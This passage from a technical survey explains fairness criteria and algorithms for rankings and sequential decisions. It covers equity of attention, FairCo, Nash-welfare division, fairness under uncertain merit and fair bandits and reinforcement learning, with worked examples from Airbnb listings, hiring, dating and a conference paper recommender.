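The value of attention can also change over time. A restaurant gains more from a top place at lunchtime than mid-afternoon, and a news story gains more in its first hour. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, define an item's income as its exposure multiplied by the income per unit of exposure at that moment. They require total income over many rankings to be proportional to relevance. If two equally good restaurants each come first half the time, but one gets all the lunch hours, the rankings meet the exposure criterion but not this one.

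Their algorithm fills each list from the top, weighing an item's relevance against how far its income has fallen behind. They tested it on standard search data, arbitrarily assigning the documents income patterns from real advertising and shopping records. In the smaller of two data sets, with known relevance, sorting by relevance gave an income unfairness of 24.2. The new method reduced this to 1.2 but lowered the quality of the top five results by 12%. The best competing method reached 1.3 with a slightly larger loss of quality.

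These figures support the underlying argument less than they seem to. Li and colleagues adapted all the rival methods to target equal income too, so the comparison doesn't show how unequal incomes become when a system equalizes only exposure. The algorithm must also be given the income each unit of exposure will earn, which a real platform would have to estimate.

A fair income rule also requires the ranking to make up for what happens after employers see the applicants. If employers contacted women half as often as equally relevant men in the same position, women would need twice the exposure to receive as many contacts. This is impossible with six applicants, because no order gives one group more than 1.8 times the other's exposure. It may be possible in a longer list, but some men would then be ranked lower because of employers' prejudice.

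All of these criteria assume that attention is welcome. *Signed Exposure* (2026) considers systems in which attention can harm people, depending on whether they are willing to receive it. It proves that a designer of such a system generally cannot equalize both exposure and the harm from it, even when every person's willingness is known.

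## Individual fairness over many rankings: Airbnb hosts

A lottery can give two equally good candidates the same chance of coming first, but it keeps no record of the results, so one of them may come first every time over a few searches. A ranker that records who came first can put the other candidate first next time.

Suppose hosts A and B have relevances of 0.51 and 0.49 for travellers looking for a flat, and only the first result gets any attention. Any single ranking gives one host all the attention, even though their relevances differ by only 0.02. Sorting by relevance puts A first in every search, so after ten searches B has still had no attention.

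Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore judge a series of rankings as a whole. They require each host's accumulated attention to be proportional to the host's accumulated relevance. They scale both quantities so that each search adds 1 to the total attention and 1 to the total relevance. In a fair series the two are then equal for every host, and the departure from fairness is

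Unfairness = Σ |Attention(i) − Relevance(i)|, summed over all hosts i

If the condition holds for every host, it also holds for every group of hosts, because a group's totals are the sums of its members' totals. The table shows what happens if, for each search, the ranker chooses the order that leaves the least unfairness afterward.

| Search | Deserved so far (A / B) | Who comes first | Turns so far (A / B) | Unfairness |
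|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 / 0.49 | A | 1 / 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.02 / 0.98 | B | 1 / 1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.53 / 1.47 | A | 2 / 1 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 2.04 / 1.96 | B | 2 / 2 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 5.10 / 4.90 | B | 5 / 5 | 0.20 |

Sorting by relevance would give an unfairness of 9.8 after ten searches. About halfway through a hundred searches, A gets an extra turn, and by the end the totals are exactly 51 and 49. A lottery with these odds would also be fair on average, but in 11% of cases one host would get at least eight of the first ten turns.

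### The integer program and its quality floor

With many hosts and places, the ranker has to solve an optimization problem for each search. Let X(i, j) be 1 if host i gets place j and 0 otherwise. Let w(j) be the attention that place j receives and r(i) the host's relevance to the current search. The program minimizes

Σ |Attention(i) + w(j) − Relevance(i) − r(i)| × X(i, j), summed over all hosts i and places j

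Each host gets one place and each place goes to one host. The unknowns must be whole numbers because the program produces one list, whereas the linear program for exposure produces probabilities. A final constraint sets a floor on quality by requiring the DCG at the top of the new list to be at least θ times the best possible value.

The floor applies to each list separately, so a small change in it can have a large effect. Putting B first keeps 95.4% of the quality, as measured by the version of DCG that Biega and colleagues use. The hosts therefore take turns if the floor is 95%, but A always comes first if it is 96%. Biega and colleagues mention a floor on average quality as an alternative. Taking turns keeps 97.7% of the quality on average, so it would meet an average floor of 96%.

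### Listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong

Biega and colleagues tested the program on public data about 3,944 Airbnb listings in Boston, 1,728 in Geneva and 4,529 in Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as the relevance scores. In the simplest test, they repeated one search 20,000 times for each city. The tests were simulations, so no travellers saw the reordered lists.

A full program for Boston would have more than 15 million unknowns. The researchers therefore reordered only 100 listings at a time, combining the most relevant ones with those that had the largest attention deficits.

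When only the first place received attention, sorting by rating increased unfairness by the same amount with every search. Without a quality floor, the program kept unfairness from growing over the long run. But the ratings were so similar that nearly every host deserved one turn in first place per cycle, meaning as many searches as there were listings. Unfairness therefore came close to zero only about once per cycle, or about five times in 20,000 searches in Boston.

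More unfairness remained when the quality floor was higher. In some runs it grew steadily for long stretches, because none of the 100 candidates was both owed attention and relevant enough to come first. Results improved when the researchers alternated between seven rankings based on different ratings, such as cleanliness and location. These ratings had more ties at the top, so the program could reorder hosts without lowering quality.

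The method works well here largely because guests give nearly all hosts high ratings. In artificial data where relevance fell exponentially from one rank to the next, any floor of 50% or more kept the most relevant person first in every ranking. People who seldom appear in searches are also harder to compensate. In a test with 20,000 queries on question-and-answer data, each person appeared in relatively few rankings, so the method took longer to reach fairness.

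### FairCo: correcting deficits while learning from clicks

Equity of attention takes relevance scores as given, but a new platform has to learn them from clicks, which depend on position. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) presents FairCo, an algorithm that addresses both unfair exposure and the position bias in clicks.

In their example, a news site has ten right-leaning and ten left-leaning articles. The right-leaning articles interest 51% of readers and the left-leaning ones interest the other 49%. Sorting by relevance puts all the right-leaning articles on top, so a small gap in relevance again becomes a large gap in exposure. If the site doesn't know how relevant each article is and sorts by clicks, the articles that get the first clicks move up and get more clicks.

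FairCo corrects for an article's position in the ranking by dividing each click by the probability that the reader looked at that position. If half the readers look at the third position, a click there counts as two. The average over all readers then approaches the article's true relevance, as long as every article has some chance of being seen.

To correct unfairness, FairCo divides each group's accumulated exposure by its merit, which is its average relevance. A group's deficit is the gap between its own ratio and the highest ratio of any group. FairCo then sorts by

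estimated relevance + λ × deficit

A group can be a political leaning, a seller or a single item. The constant λ sets the strength of the correction. A high value can make groups swing between the top and bottom of the ranking, while a low value corrects slowly. Morik and colleagues found that λ = 0.01 worked well in all their experiments.

They prove that the average deficit per search shrinks to zero for any positive λ, however unfair past rankings were. Relevance lies between 0 and 1, so once a deficit exceeds 1/λ, the correction outweighs any difference in relevance and puts the disadvantaged group on top. The accumulated deficit therefore stays below a fixed limit, so its average approaches zero as the number of searches grows. The proof assumes that putting a group on top reduces its deficit, which excludes cases where even the lowest places give the other group too much exposure.

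This guarantee is weaker than full compensation. Suppose two hosts have relevances of 0.75 and 0.25, only first place counts, and λ is 0.01. The second host needs a deficit of more than 50 to overtake the first. The first host therefore ranks first 38 times in a row, and then the second ranks first one time in four. The second host's share of first places approaches the fair 25%, but the host never makes up for the first places missed at the start.

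In simulations with 30 news articles and 3,000 readers, FairCo greatly reduced unfairness with a small loss of ranking quality, even when the first readers all leaned the same way. A version of the linear program, solved again for each reader, took much more computation and did no better. FairCo also worked on film ratings, with five studios as the groups and simulated users. In that test, making clicks proportional to merit sometimes made exposure less fair, so a platform has to choose whether to make clicks or exposure fair.

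### Why the ranker needs a memory

Both methods can return different rankings for identical searches, because the right order depends on earlier searches. In an MDP, the state has to include each host's accumulated attention and relevance. The action is a ranking, and the transition adds the attention and relevance from the latest search to the totals. A new host starts with a balance of zero, between hosts who are owed attention and hosts who have had too much.

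Neither method plans ahead, although planning could help. Biega and colleagues' program minimizes unfairness after the current search because the next search is unknown. Suppose that A and B have relevances of 0.51 and 0.49 in one search and 0.9 and 0.1 in the next. Without a quality floor, the program puts A on top in the first search and B on top in the second. Putting B on top first and then A would leave the hosts with the same totals, but the top listings would have relevances of 0.49 and 0.9 instead of 0.51 and 0.1.

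### Similarity beyond relevance

Equity of attention treats people as similar if their relevance scores are similar, so it inherits any bias in the scores. *Individually Fair Ranking* (Bower, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) returns to the older idea of measuring similarity separately. For example, if every applicant in a pool changed gender and nothing else, the ranking should stay the same.

The method first finds which patterns in the data predict a sensitive attribute, such as age, and ignores differences along those patterns when it measures how far apart two people are. Two pools of candidates are close if their members can be paired so that the total distance between paired members is small. During training, the method searches for close pools that receive very different scores and penalizes the model for the difference.

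Bower and colleagues tested this on pools of ten people from the German credit data. They built the similarity measure from age, then switched everyone's gender. With a strong enough penalty, the rankings did not change, and their quality stayed relatively high. Deleting the age-related information before training made rankings more sensitive to gender than applying no correction, possibly because the model relied more on gender without the information about age.

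This criterion and equity of attention protect against different harms. Even with a similar score, host B comes second every time if the platform sorts by score. Taking turns in proportion to relevance prevents this, but it does not help a host whose score is low because of prejudice. Measuring similarity also requires deciding which differences between people are irrelevant, which is as hard for rankings as it is for classifiers.

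### Dividing places so that nobody envies another

A third approach drops the link between exposure and relevance. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* points out that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to relevance rather than, say, to its square. Saito and Joachims instead borrow two conditions from the economics of dividing goods. No item should be better off with another item's places in the rankings (envy-freeness), and no item should do worse than it would under a random order.

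Suppose two travellers each see one host. The first traveller's relevances are 0.8 for host A and 0.3 for host B, and the second's are 0.5 and 0.4. A host's benefit is the expected number of views from travellers who would want that host's flat.

| Rule | A's chance of being shown to traveller 1 / traveller 2 | A's benefit | B's benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 100% / 100% | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
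| Exposure proportional to relevance | 100% / 30% | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 50% / 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Largest product of benefits | 100% / 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Proportional exposure fails both conditions, because B would get more from A's places (0.42) or from a random order (0.35). The last rule, which maximizes Nash social welfare (the product of everyone's benefits), meets both. Maximizing the sum of benefits can leave someone with nothing, but maximizing the product avoids this because a single zero makes the product zero. Doubling anyone's benefit doubles the product, so a small gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which standard software can maximize efficiently.

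If only the first place counts, this rule always satisfies both conditions, and no other ranking can make one item better off without harming another. When lower places count too, the conditions hold only approximately, and the proof requires every item to have several near-equivalents. The researchers ran simulations with 100 users and 50 items, making some items much more popular than others. At the most extreme setting, 40% of items got over 10% less benefit under proportional exposure than they would from a random order, as did 80% when the system sorted by relevance. No item lost that much under the Nash rule, but users got less relevant results.

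The Nash rule works well when users want different things. But if all travellers have the same preferences and only the first place counts, it gives two hosts half the turns in first place each, whether their relevances are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.9 and 0.1. A variant raises each host's benefit to the power of the host's total relevance before multiplying the benefits together. With relevances of 0.9 and 0.1, it would give the hosts 90% and 10% of the turns, as equity of attention does. In the simulations, this variant reduced envy by more than 40% compared with proportional exposure, and the loss to users was at most about 4%.

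### When a later turn comes too late

Adding up attention over time assumes that a turn next month makes up for one missed today. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (*Fair ranking*, 2022) criticize this assumption, along with the larger body of work that judges only a single ranking. A job candidate gains nothing from a high rank after the employer has filled the vacancy. Early exposure also brings sales and reviews, which raise an item's later rankings. FairCo can correct for clicks that an item gets because of its position, but reviews may really change what travellers want. A host who gets reviews first then has a higher relevance and a claim to more attention. Patro and colleagues warn that small sellers denied early exposure might not survive.

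Users who are owed attention may also leave before they receive it. In *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026) found that people with few matches on a large Japanese dating platform in February 2025 were much less likely to return in March. Return rates rose most with the first few matches. This is a correlation, and may arise partly or wholly because keener users both get more matches and return more often.

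Kishimoto and colleagues designed a ranker, MRet, that estimates how each user's chance of staying rises with the number of matches. It ranks candidates by how much a match would increase the two people's combined chances of staying. In a simulation with 2,000 artificial users, MRet kept more users than a random order, a ranker that maximized matches, or FairCo, which gave some users more matches than they needed to stay and others too few. MRet produced only about 70% as many matches as the ranker that maximized them.

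The researchers then simulated 1,000 men and 1,000 women using the platform's data, in which matches were rare. MRet kept the most users. FairCo and the random order produced few matches and kept far fewer users than maximizing matches did. The comparison may understate how well FairCo can do, because the researchers set λ to 100 in their main tests with artificial users. That is 10,000 times the value Morik and colleagues used, and it leaves relevance with almost no influence. FairCo did best in the tests with artificial users when λ was 0.1, but it still kept fewer users than MRet.

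These results are evidence against using equal or proportional exposure to keep people on a platform, but they do not show that retention is a better definition of fairness. Helping someone who will stay however badly the platform treats them does little to improve retention, so under MRet loyal users could lose out to those more likely to leave.

A running total of attention can also reward manipulation. Patro and colleagues note that a seller can list the same item several times. If two hosts are equally good and one lists the same flat twice, equal attention for each listing gives that host two thirds of the total. Adding up attention by host would remove this advantage, but it requires the platform to recognise duplicates.

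The totals are also only estimates. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) points out that attention can depend on neighbouring items as well as on rank. An item that looks very different from the rest of the list may draw attention away from the others. The paper suggests reshuffling lists to avoid such combinations, because nobody knows how to estimate attention reliably when they occur. If a host often appears beside a listing of this kind, the ranker will overestimate the attention the host has received and will not make up the shortfall later.

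## Ranking under uncertain merit: a conference paper recommender

Under equity of attention, a host's relevance of 0.51 is treated as known, although it is an estimate from a limited number of ratings. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, argue that this uncertainty is a main cause of unfairness. If employers could see applicants' true merit, sorting by it would be both fair and best for the employer, but sorting by estimates can put the worse of two applicants first every time.

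Suppose two applicants have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8. The gap is weak evidence that the first is better, but a sorted list always puts her first. Singh and colleagues want the two treated similarly because nobody knows which is better, not because the numbers are close. They therefore base fair treatment on the evidence about merit instead of the similarity measure that individual fairness requires.

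### A chance that matches the odds

Singh and colleagues represent merit as a probability distribution, which the ranker works out from grades, reviews or other evidence. From this distribution one can calculate how likely each candidate is to be among the best k. A ranking procedure is φ-fair if

P(x is ranked in the top k) ≥ φ × P(x is truly among the k best), for every candidate x and every k

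The user sets φ between 0, which imposes no constraint, and 1, which is full fairness.

Suppose applicant A's merit is known to be 0.6, while B's is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2. B's mean is 0.55, so sorting by the mean always puts A first, although B is better half the time. Full fairness puts each of them first half the time. Because B's actual merit is unknown at the time of ranking, this lowers the expected merit in first place from 0.6 to 0.575. With φ = 0.8, B needs to come first only 40% of the time, and the expected merit is 0.58.

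Thompson sampling, a simple algorithm, achieves full fairness. It draws one possible merit for each candidate from the distribution and ranks the candidates by these draws. Each candidate's probability of getting a given rank then equals the probability, under the distribution, that she deserves it.

For a lower φ, the ranker can use Thompson sampling with probability φ and sort by mean merit otherwise. This is fast but can lose more merit than necessary. Suppose a is known to have a merit of 1, b and c each have a merit of 1 or 0 with equal chance, and only the first two places count, equally. A ranker that always keeps a in the top two loses no merit, and it can reach a φ of 12/13 by varying the order. Mixing in Thompson sampling would lose merit by sometimes dropping a to third place. Singh and colleagues find the best procedure for a given φ with a linear program over each candidate's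 chance of taking each rank, as in the exposure method. The program is practical for several hundred candidates.

### Films and conference papers

The first experiment used 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens data set. A film's merit was the average rating all users would give it, which is unknown because most users have not rated most films. Singh and colleagues kept only a tenth of the ratings to make the uncertainty substantial. For each film, they started with the equivalent of one imaginary rating, divided among the five possible scores in the same proportions as in the whole data set, and then added the film's real ratings. A film with few ratings therefore had a wide distribution of possible merit.

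When the program ranked 40 films from one genre, full fairness lowered NDCG by less than one percentage point compared with sorting by the mean. Under the most extreme settings, the loss was 2%, which Singh and colleagues say the industry would consider substantial.

For the second experiment, which had real users, the researchers built a paper recommender in 2020 for KDD, a data mining conference held online that year. It scored each paper for each participant, mainly by comparing the paper's words with those in the participant's publications. Of the 923 people who signed up, 461 used the system. The researchers had randomly assigned participants to see papers either sorted by score or ranked by Thompson sampling.

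Thompson sampling needs a distribution for each score, and the researchers had to assume one. They reasoned that every accepted paper must interest somebody, so if a paper scores low for everyone, its scores are probably unreliable. They used a normal distribution around each score and chose its standard deviation so that the paper's highest score plus two standard deviations equalled 1.1. A paper with a highest score of 0.9 got a standard deviation of 0.1, and one with a highest score of 0.5 got 0.3.

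| Measure | Sorted by score | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 213 | 248 |
| Inequality of exposure among papers (Gini coefficient) | 0.330 | 0.300 |
| Pages of five papers viewed per user | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Abstracts read per user | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar per user | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| PDFs read per user | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks per user | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every paper gets the same exposure. Thompson sampling also roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. People in the fair condition read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars. None of the differences in user activity were statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out real losses of this size. The share of users who read any abstract was similar (43% and 41%), so a few heavy users may explain much of the gap.

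The experiment also cannot show that papers got the chances they deserved, because nobody measured their true relevance. The researchers chose the standard deviations themselves, and giving low-scoring papers wider distributions naturally spreads exposure.

### Whether uncertainty justifies a lottery

Uncertainty alone gives an employer no reason to randomize. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that if the decision maker knows the full probability distribution, some fixed choice always has an expected value at least as high as that of any lottery. The loss of 0.025 in the two-applicant example illustrates this.

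*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) takes another argument from the philosopher John Broome, who holds that everyone with a claim to a scarce good should get a chance at it, even if some must go without. The φ-fair criterion adds that this chance should match the candidate's odds of being among the best.

Goldberg and colleagues offer a different argument when the distribution is unknown. Suppose the employer knows only that B's merit lies between 0.2 and 0.9. Always choosing A could be wrong every time, while a coin toss picks the better applicant half the time, whatever B's merit is. For larger pools, their method finds the lottery that does best in the worst case. That lottery never selects a candidate while rejecting another whose whole range of possible merit is higher.

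Some research funders already use lotteries. The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates a range for each proposal's quality and draws lots among those whose range includes the funding cutoff. Applicants may still object. Lee and colleagues cite research in which people's judgments of a random procedure depended partly on how familiar it was. It is also hard to verify that a one-off draw was random. Singh and colleagues reply that choosing someone with a grade average of 3.91 over someone with 3.90 is essentially random too, though easier to defend.

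A harder problem is that the criterion ignores how much better one candidate is than another. Suppose one research proposal has a merit of 1 for certain, while another has a 1% chance of a merit of 200 and is otherwise worthless. The second has twice the expected merit, but a fully fair ranking policy puts it first only 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues answer that a funder who values such long shots should redefine merit, for example as the probability of a major breakthrough. But this weakens the case for randomizing, because an employer could equally define merit as expected performance, which is 0.6 for A and 0.55 for B. Merit would then be certain, and always putting A first would be perfectly fair. The case for randomizing therefore depends on the view that people deserve to be treated according to their actual merit rather than the best available prediction of it.

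### When predictions are less certain for one group

Full fairness can greatly reduce the expected merit of recommendations when a system has little information about one group. Singh and colleagues imagine a job portal that recommends one candidate. A majority candidate is known to have a merit of 1. Suppose there are also ten minority candidates, one with a merit of 1.05 and the rest with none, but the available information doesn't show which is the best. Full fairness then requires recommending each minority candidate a tenth of the time, for an expected merit of 0.105. Identifying the best candidate would raise expected merit by 0.05 without the fairness rule and by 0.945 with it, so the rule gives the portal a much stronger reason to collect better information. Singh and colleagues have not proved that fairness always strengthens this incentive.

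Rastogi and Joachims (2024), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, study the same imbalance when a ranking only decides the order in which people read applications. In their example, 12,000 applicants compete for 500 college places. A model gives 1,000 of the 10,000 majority applicants a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has less information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them a 10% chance. Even if these predictions are perfectly calibrated within both groups, staff who read applications in order of probability will fill the class before they reach any minority applicants, about 200 of whom are expected to be qualified.

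Their equal-opportunity ranking requires the top k to contain the same fraction of each group's qualified members, in expectation, for every k:

expected qualified from A in the top k / expected qualified in A = expected qualified from B in the top k / expected qualified in B

The expected number of qualified people is the sum of each person's probability of being qualified. A random order satisfies this rule on average, and the aim is to keep that property while using the predictions. In the college example, staff following the rule would need to read about 1,300 applications to find 500 qualified people, compared with about 560 when sorting by probability. Of those 1,300 applications, 840 would come from the minority group.

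Like FA\*IR, the algorithm keeps a sorted queue for each group, but it picks whichever of the two leading candidates leaves the smaller gap between the two fractions. Rastogi and Joachims illustrate it with a medical trial. Group A has 17 people with detailed test results, group B has eight without them, and each group is expected to contain four eligible people. The first choice is between a person from A with a 0.9 probability of being eligible and a person from B with a 0.6 probability. Picking the person from A would leave a gap of 0.9/4 = 0.225, while picking the person from B would leave a gap of 0.6/4 = 0.15, so the algorithm picks the person from B.

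| Rule | Top four | Expected eligible from A / B | Gap between fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by probability | A 0.9, A 0.9, A 0.8, A 0.7 | 3.3 / 0 | 0.83 |
| Shares in proportion to group size | three from A, one from B | 2.6 / 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Equal opportunity | B 0.6, A 0.9, B 0.6, A 0.9 | 1.8 / 1.2 | 0.15 |

The equal-opportunity list contains 3.0 eligible people on average instead of 3.3. Unlike FA\*IR, the algorithm requires no target share or designated protected group. It also uses no lottery, so its guarantee applies to each individual list. The gap is at most half the sum of the two fractions considered at the first step, which is 0.19 here.

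Rastogi and Joachims tested the algorithm on artificial groups of about 30 people each. In the next table, unfairness is the sum of the gaps over all ranks, and usefulness measures how much earlier qualified people appear in the list than in a random order.

| Method | Unfairness / usefulness, large difference in certainty | Unfairness / usefulness, small difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 1.1 / 10.4 | 1.0 / 14.6 |
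| Sort by probability | 15.4 / 12.1 | 2.6 / 14.6 |
| Shares in proportion to group size | 11.1 / 10.1 | 2.4 / 14.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 11.8 / 7.7 | 4.5 / 12.8 |
| Random order | 6.0 / 0 | 6.5 / 0 |

The algorithm minimizes this gap directly, so its low unfairness is expected and less informative than its usefulness. It keeps 86% of the benefit of sorting when certainty differs greatly between groups, and nearly all of it when the difference is small. Thompson sampling does badly partly because it does not account for groups and partly because the test evaluates single lists, where even a random order has gaps by chance.

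The task with census data from Alabama and New York was to find people earning over $50,000, and the gap stayed close to zero when checked against actual incomes. The researchers also found signs that some Amazon search results favoured Amazon's own brands, but they caution that this is not conclusive because they did not have Amazon's relevance model.

The method assumes that probabilities are calibrated within each group and that human reviewers judge everyone correctly. It does not change the order within each group, so reviewers may still not read an application from a qualified minority applicant ranked near the bottom. But reading more applications from the less familiar group produces data that can make later predictions more accurate.

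### Biased scores

More data reduces uncertainty but does not remove a bias that affects all the data, and randomizing over biased beliefs reproduces that bias. Suppose prejudiced references convince the employer that B has only a 10% chance of having a merit of 0.9, when the true chance is 50%. Thompson sampling then puts B first 10% of the time, so φ is 1 under the employer's beliefs but 0.2 under the true odds. If the references instead make B's good value look like 0.55, B never comes first.

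Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, set out five conditions that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them to divide exposure:

- **Credibility:** items with higher true merit get higher scores.
- **Consistency:** scores settle down as data accumulates.
- **Stability:** repeated runs give similar scores.
- **Comparability:** ratios between scores match ratios between true merits.
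- **Availability:** every item has an unbiased score.

They simulated users whose clicks depended on both relevance and position, then trained a ranking model with a standard correction for position bias. In all three data sets, two artificial and one of Wikipedia articles, the scores met the first three conditions but failed the last two. The rank correlations between inferred and true relevance were only 0.09, 0.23 and 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. Scores can therefore be stable and repeatable but still be poor guides to individual merit, so an estimate of uncertainty based on repeated runs would be far too low.

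Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. The scores failed on availability because their distribution differed from that of the true labels, but some difference is inevitable when the scores are continuous and the labels are a few whole grades. The models also had only two or three features to learn from. The average inferred relevance of each group was nearly right, and using inferred instead of true relevance usually changed the measured group fairness very little, for example from 3.42 to 3.41. But when one group was much larger than the other, the errors could make a system look fairer than it was.

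Language models used to judge relevance make systematic errors too. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that several open-weight models overrated passages and that passage length and words shared with the query influenced their judgments. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) found that disagreements with human judges clustered in particular kinds of query, such as requests for definitions. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) found that ranking models used as judges favoured their own results and those of related models. Adding random noise to the scores would not correct these errors.

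Singh and colleagues accept that a biased merit distribution leads to unfair rankings, but they argue that the distribution is still the right place to deal with bias. For example, an admissions officer who thinks that tutoring inflates rich applicants' test scores should state how likely each level of merit is, given an applicant's score and wealth, instead of subtracting an arbitrary number of points. Others can then examine and dispute that assumption, although settling the dispute requires evidence from outside the biased scores.

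If the direction of a bias is known, a ranker can use uncertainty to limit the correction. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (Heuss, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) does this for search results that contain gender stereotypes. It raises the scores of unbiased documents and lowers those of biased ones by up to a chosen number of standard deviations, so documents swap places only where the ranking model was unsure. For the two applicants, a correction of 0.2 standard deviations would raise B's score from 0.55 to 0.62 and put B above A. The user must decide in advance which group to favour, because a measure of uncertainty does not show which group the scores underrate.

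## Never favouring the worse option while learning: a hiring model

The rankers in the previous section used whatever evidence they had, but a firm that hires every month produces its own, because it learns about a college's graduates only by hiring them. In the earlier example, 28 of the firm's 40 recruits from the old college did well, and so did one of its two from the new college. The firm must decide whom to hire next without knowing which college is better.

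Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, propose a rule for such decisions: never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while still learning who is better. Let π(i) be the chance of choosing option i and μ(i) its true average reward. A learning algorithm is δ-fair if, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, this condition holds in every round and for every pair of options:

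π(i) > π(j) only if μ(i) > μ(j)

The firm does not know μ, so it may favour one college only when it is nearly certain that the college is better. Until then, it must give both the same chance.

### Chained confidence intervals

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, keeps a confidence interval for each option, a range that very probably contains the true average. As long as two intervals overlap, the algorithm chooses the two options equally often. With δ at 5%, the firm's record gives the old college an interval of 70% plus or minus 38 percentage points, and the new college an interval from 0 to 100%. These overlap, so the firm has to toss a coin. If it hired equally from both colleges and their averages stayed at 70% and 50%, the intervals would separate after about 1,930 hires, or 160 years at one hire a month.

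With more options, overlapping intervals can form chains. Suppose three colleges have intervals of 40–60%, 55–75% and 70–90%. The firm can be confident that the third college is better than the first. But it can't favour the third over the second, or the second over the first, so all three must have equal chances. FairBandits finds the option with the highest upper limit, chooses at random among all options chained to it, and permanently drops the rest.

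This caution increases regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Standard algorithms keep regret low through optimism. One of them, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), picks the option with the highest plausible average reward, which is often the one with the least data. This breaks the fairness rule whenever that option turns out to be worse.

Over T rounds with k options, the regret of FairBandits is at most on the order of √(k³T ln(Tk/δ)). Its average regret per round becomes small only when T is well above k³, while UCB needs about k rounds. With ten options, that means thousands of rounds for FairBandits and tens for UCB.

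In the worst case, any fair algorithm needs about k³ rounds to learn which of k options are better. The proof uses options whose average rewards rise in steps of 1/(3k), except that any two neighbours may be equal. Telling neighbours apart takes about k² observations of an option, and until then the algorithm has to spread its choices evenly across all k options. Always choosing the best option would satisfy the fairness rule, so fairness and reward conflict only while the algorithm is learning.

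Applicants usually provide information about themselves, so Joseph and colleagues also let each population have its own unknown formula linking an application to its expected reward. A less creditworthy population may then get fewer loans overall, but any member who is at least as creditworthy as another applicant must have at least as high a chance of getting a loan. How fast an algorithm can learn fairly depends on how soon it can make accurate predictions without ever guessing. If the reward is a weighted sum of an applicant's features, the time needed grows polynomially with the number of features. If the reward depends on meeting every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no past default, the time can grow exponentially.

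Chouldechova and Roth regard these assumptions about the formula as a serious obstacle to using the rule in practice. The 2024 survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* adds that the rule assumes the populations are known in advance.

### From immediate reward to long-run value

Under a bandit rule, the firm must judge each hire by its own result alone. In the earlier hiring MDP, the first recruit from the new college is less likely to succeed than a graduate of the old one, so the firm can never favour her over the graduate. This holds even though hiring her would help later recruits and raise the firm's expected return from 7 to 8.6.

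*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues, 2016) therefore replaces the immediate reward with the optimal action value Q\*(s, a), which assumes that the firm follows the best policy after taking action a in state s. Before the firm has hired anyone from the new college, Q\* is 8.6 for that college and 8.44 for the old one, so the same rule now forbids favouring the old college.

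Jabbari and colleagues define three versions. Write L(s, a) for the chance that the learner takes action a in state s. Each version must hold in every state and round, with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

- **Exact fairness:** if Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, b), then L(s, a) ≥ L(s, b).
- **Approximate-choice fairness:** if Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, b), then L(s, a) ≥ L(s, b) − α.
- **Approximate-action fairness:** if Q\*(s, a) > Q\*(s, b) + α, then L(s, a) ≥ L(s, b).

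Approximate-choice fairness allows a small difference in the chances, so with α = 0.1 the firm could hire from the old college 55% of the time. Approximate-action fairness permits any choice between options whose values are close enough. With α = 0.2, the gap of 0.16 between the colleges is within the tolerance, so the firm could hire from the old college every month. It would lose 0.16 each time, which would reduce its return to 7. Because this small tolerance applies to every decision, the firm could permanently exclude graduates of the new college.

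### Nineteen moves or a million

The relaxed versions exist because exact fairness can make learning extremely slow. Jabbari and colleagues show this with a row of states, where moving right leads to the next state and moving left leads back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1, and the learner has to reach it to find out which.

With 20 states, 19 moves to the right are enough to reach the last one. If the reward in the last state is 0.5, every action in every state has the same value, and a fair learner must choose left and right equally often. If the reward is 1, moving right is better in every state. The learner can't tell the two cases apart until it reaches the last state, so it must choose left or right with equal probability until it happens to move right 19 times in a row. This takes 2²⁰ − 2 = 1,048,574 steps on average, or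 about 87,000 years at one decision a month.

With a third action that also leads back to the start, the learner needs 1.7 billion steps on average. Approximate-choice fairness helps only a little. If α is 0.1, the learner is allowed to go right 55% of the time but still needs about 190,000 steps.

The example is a worst case, built so that the earlier steps give no information about the final outcome. A real firm would usually get some early signs of how well a new hiring practice works. But the definition requires fairness in every possible MDP, so a learner can't assume such signs exist.

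For n states, k actions and a discount factor γ, the proofs give the following lower bounds on the number of steps before a learner comes close to the best policy:

| Version | Steps needed, at least on the order of |
|---|---|
| Exact fairness | kⁿ |
| Approximate-choice fairness | (k/(1 + kα))ⁿ |
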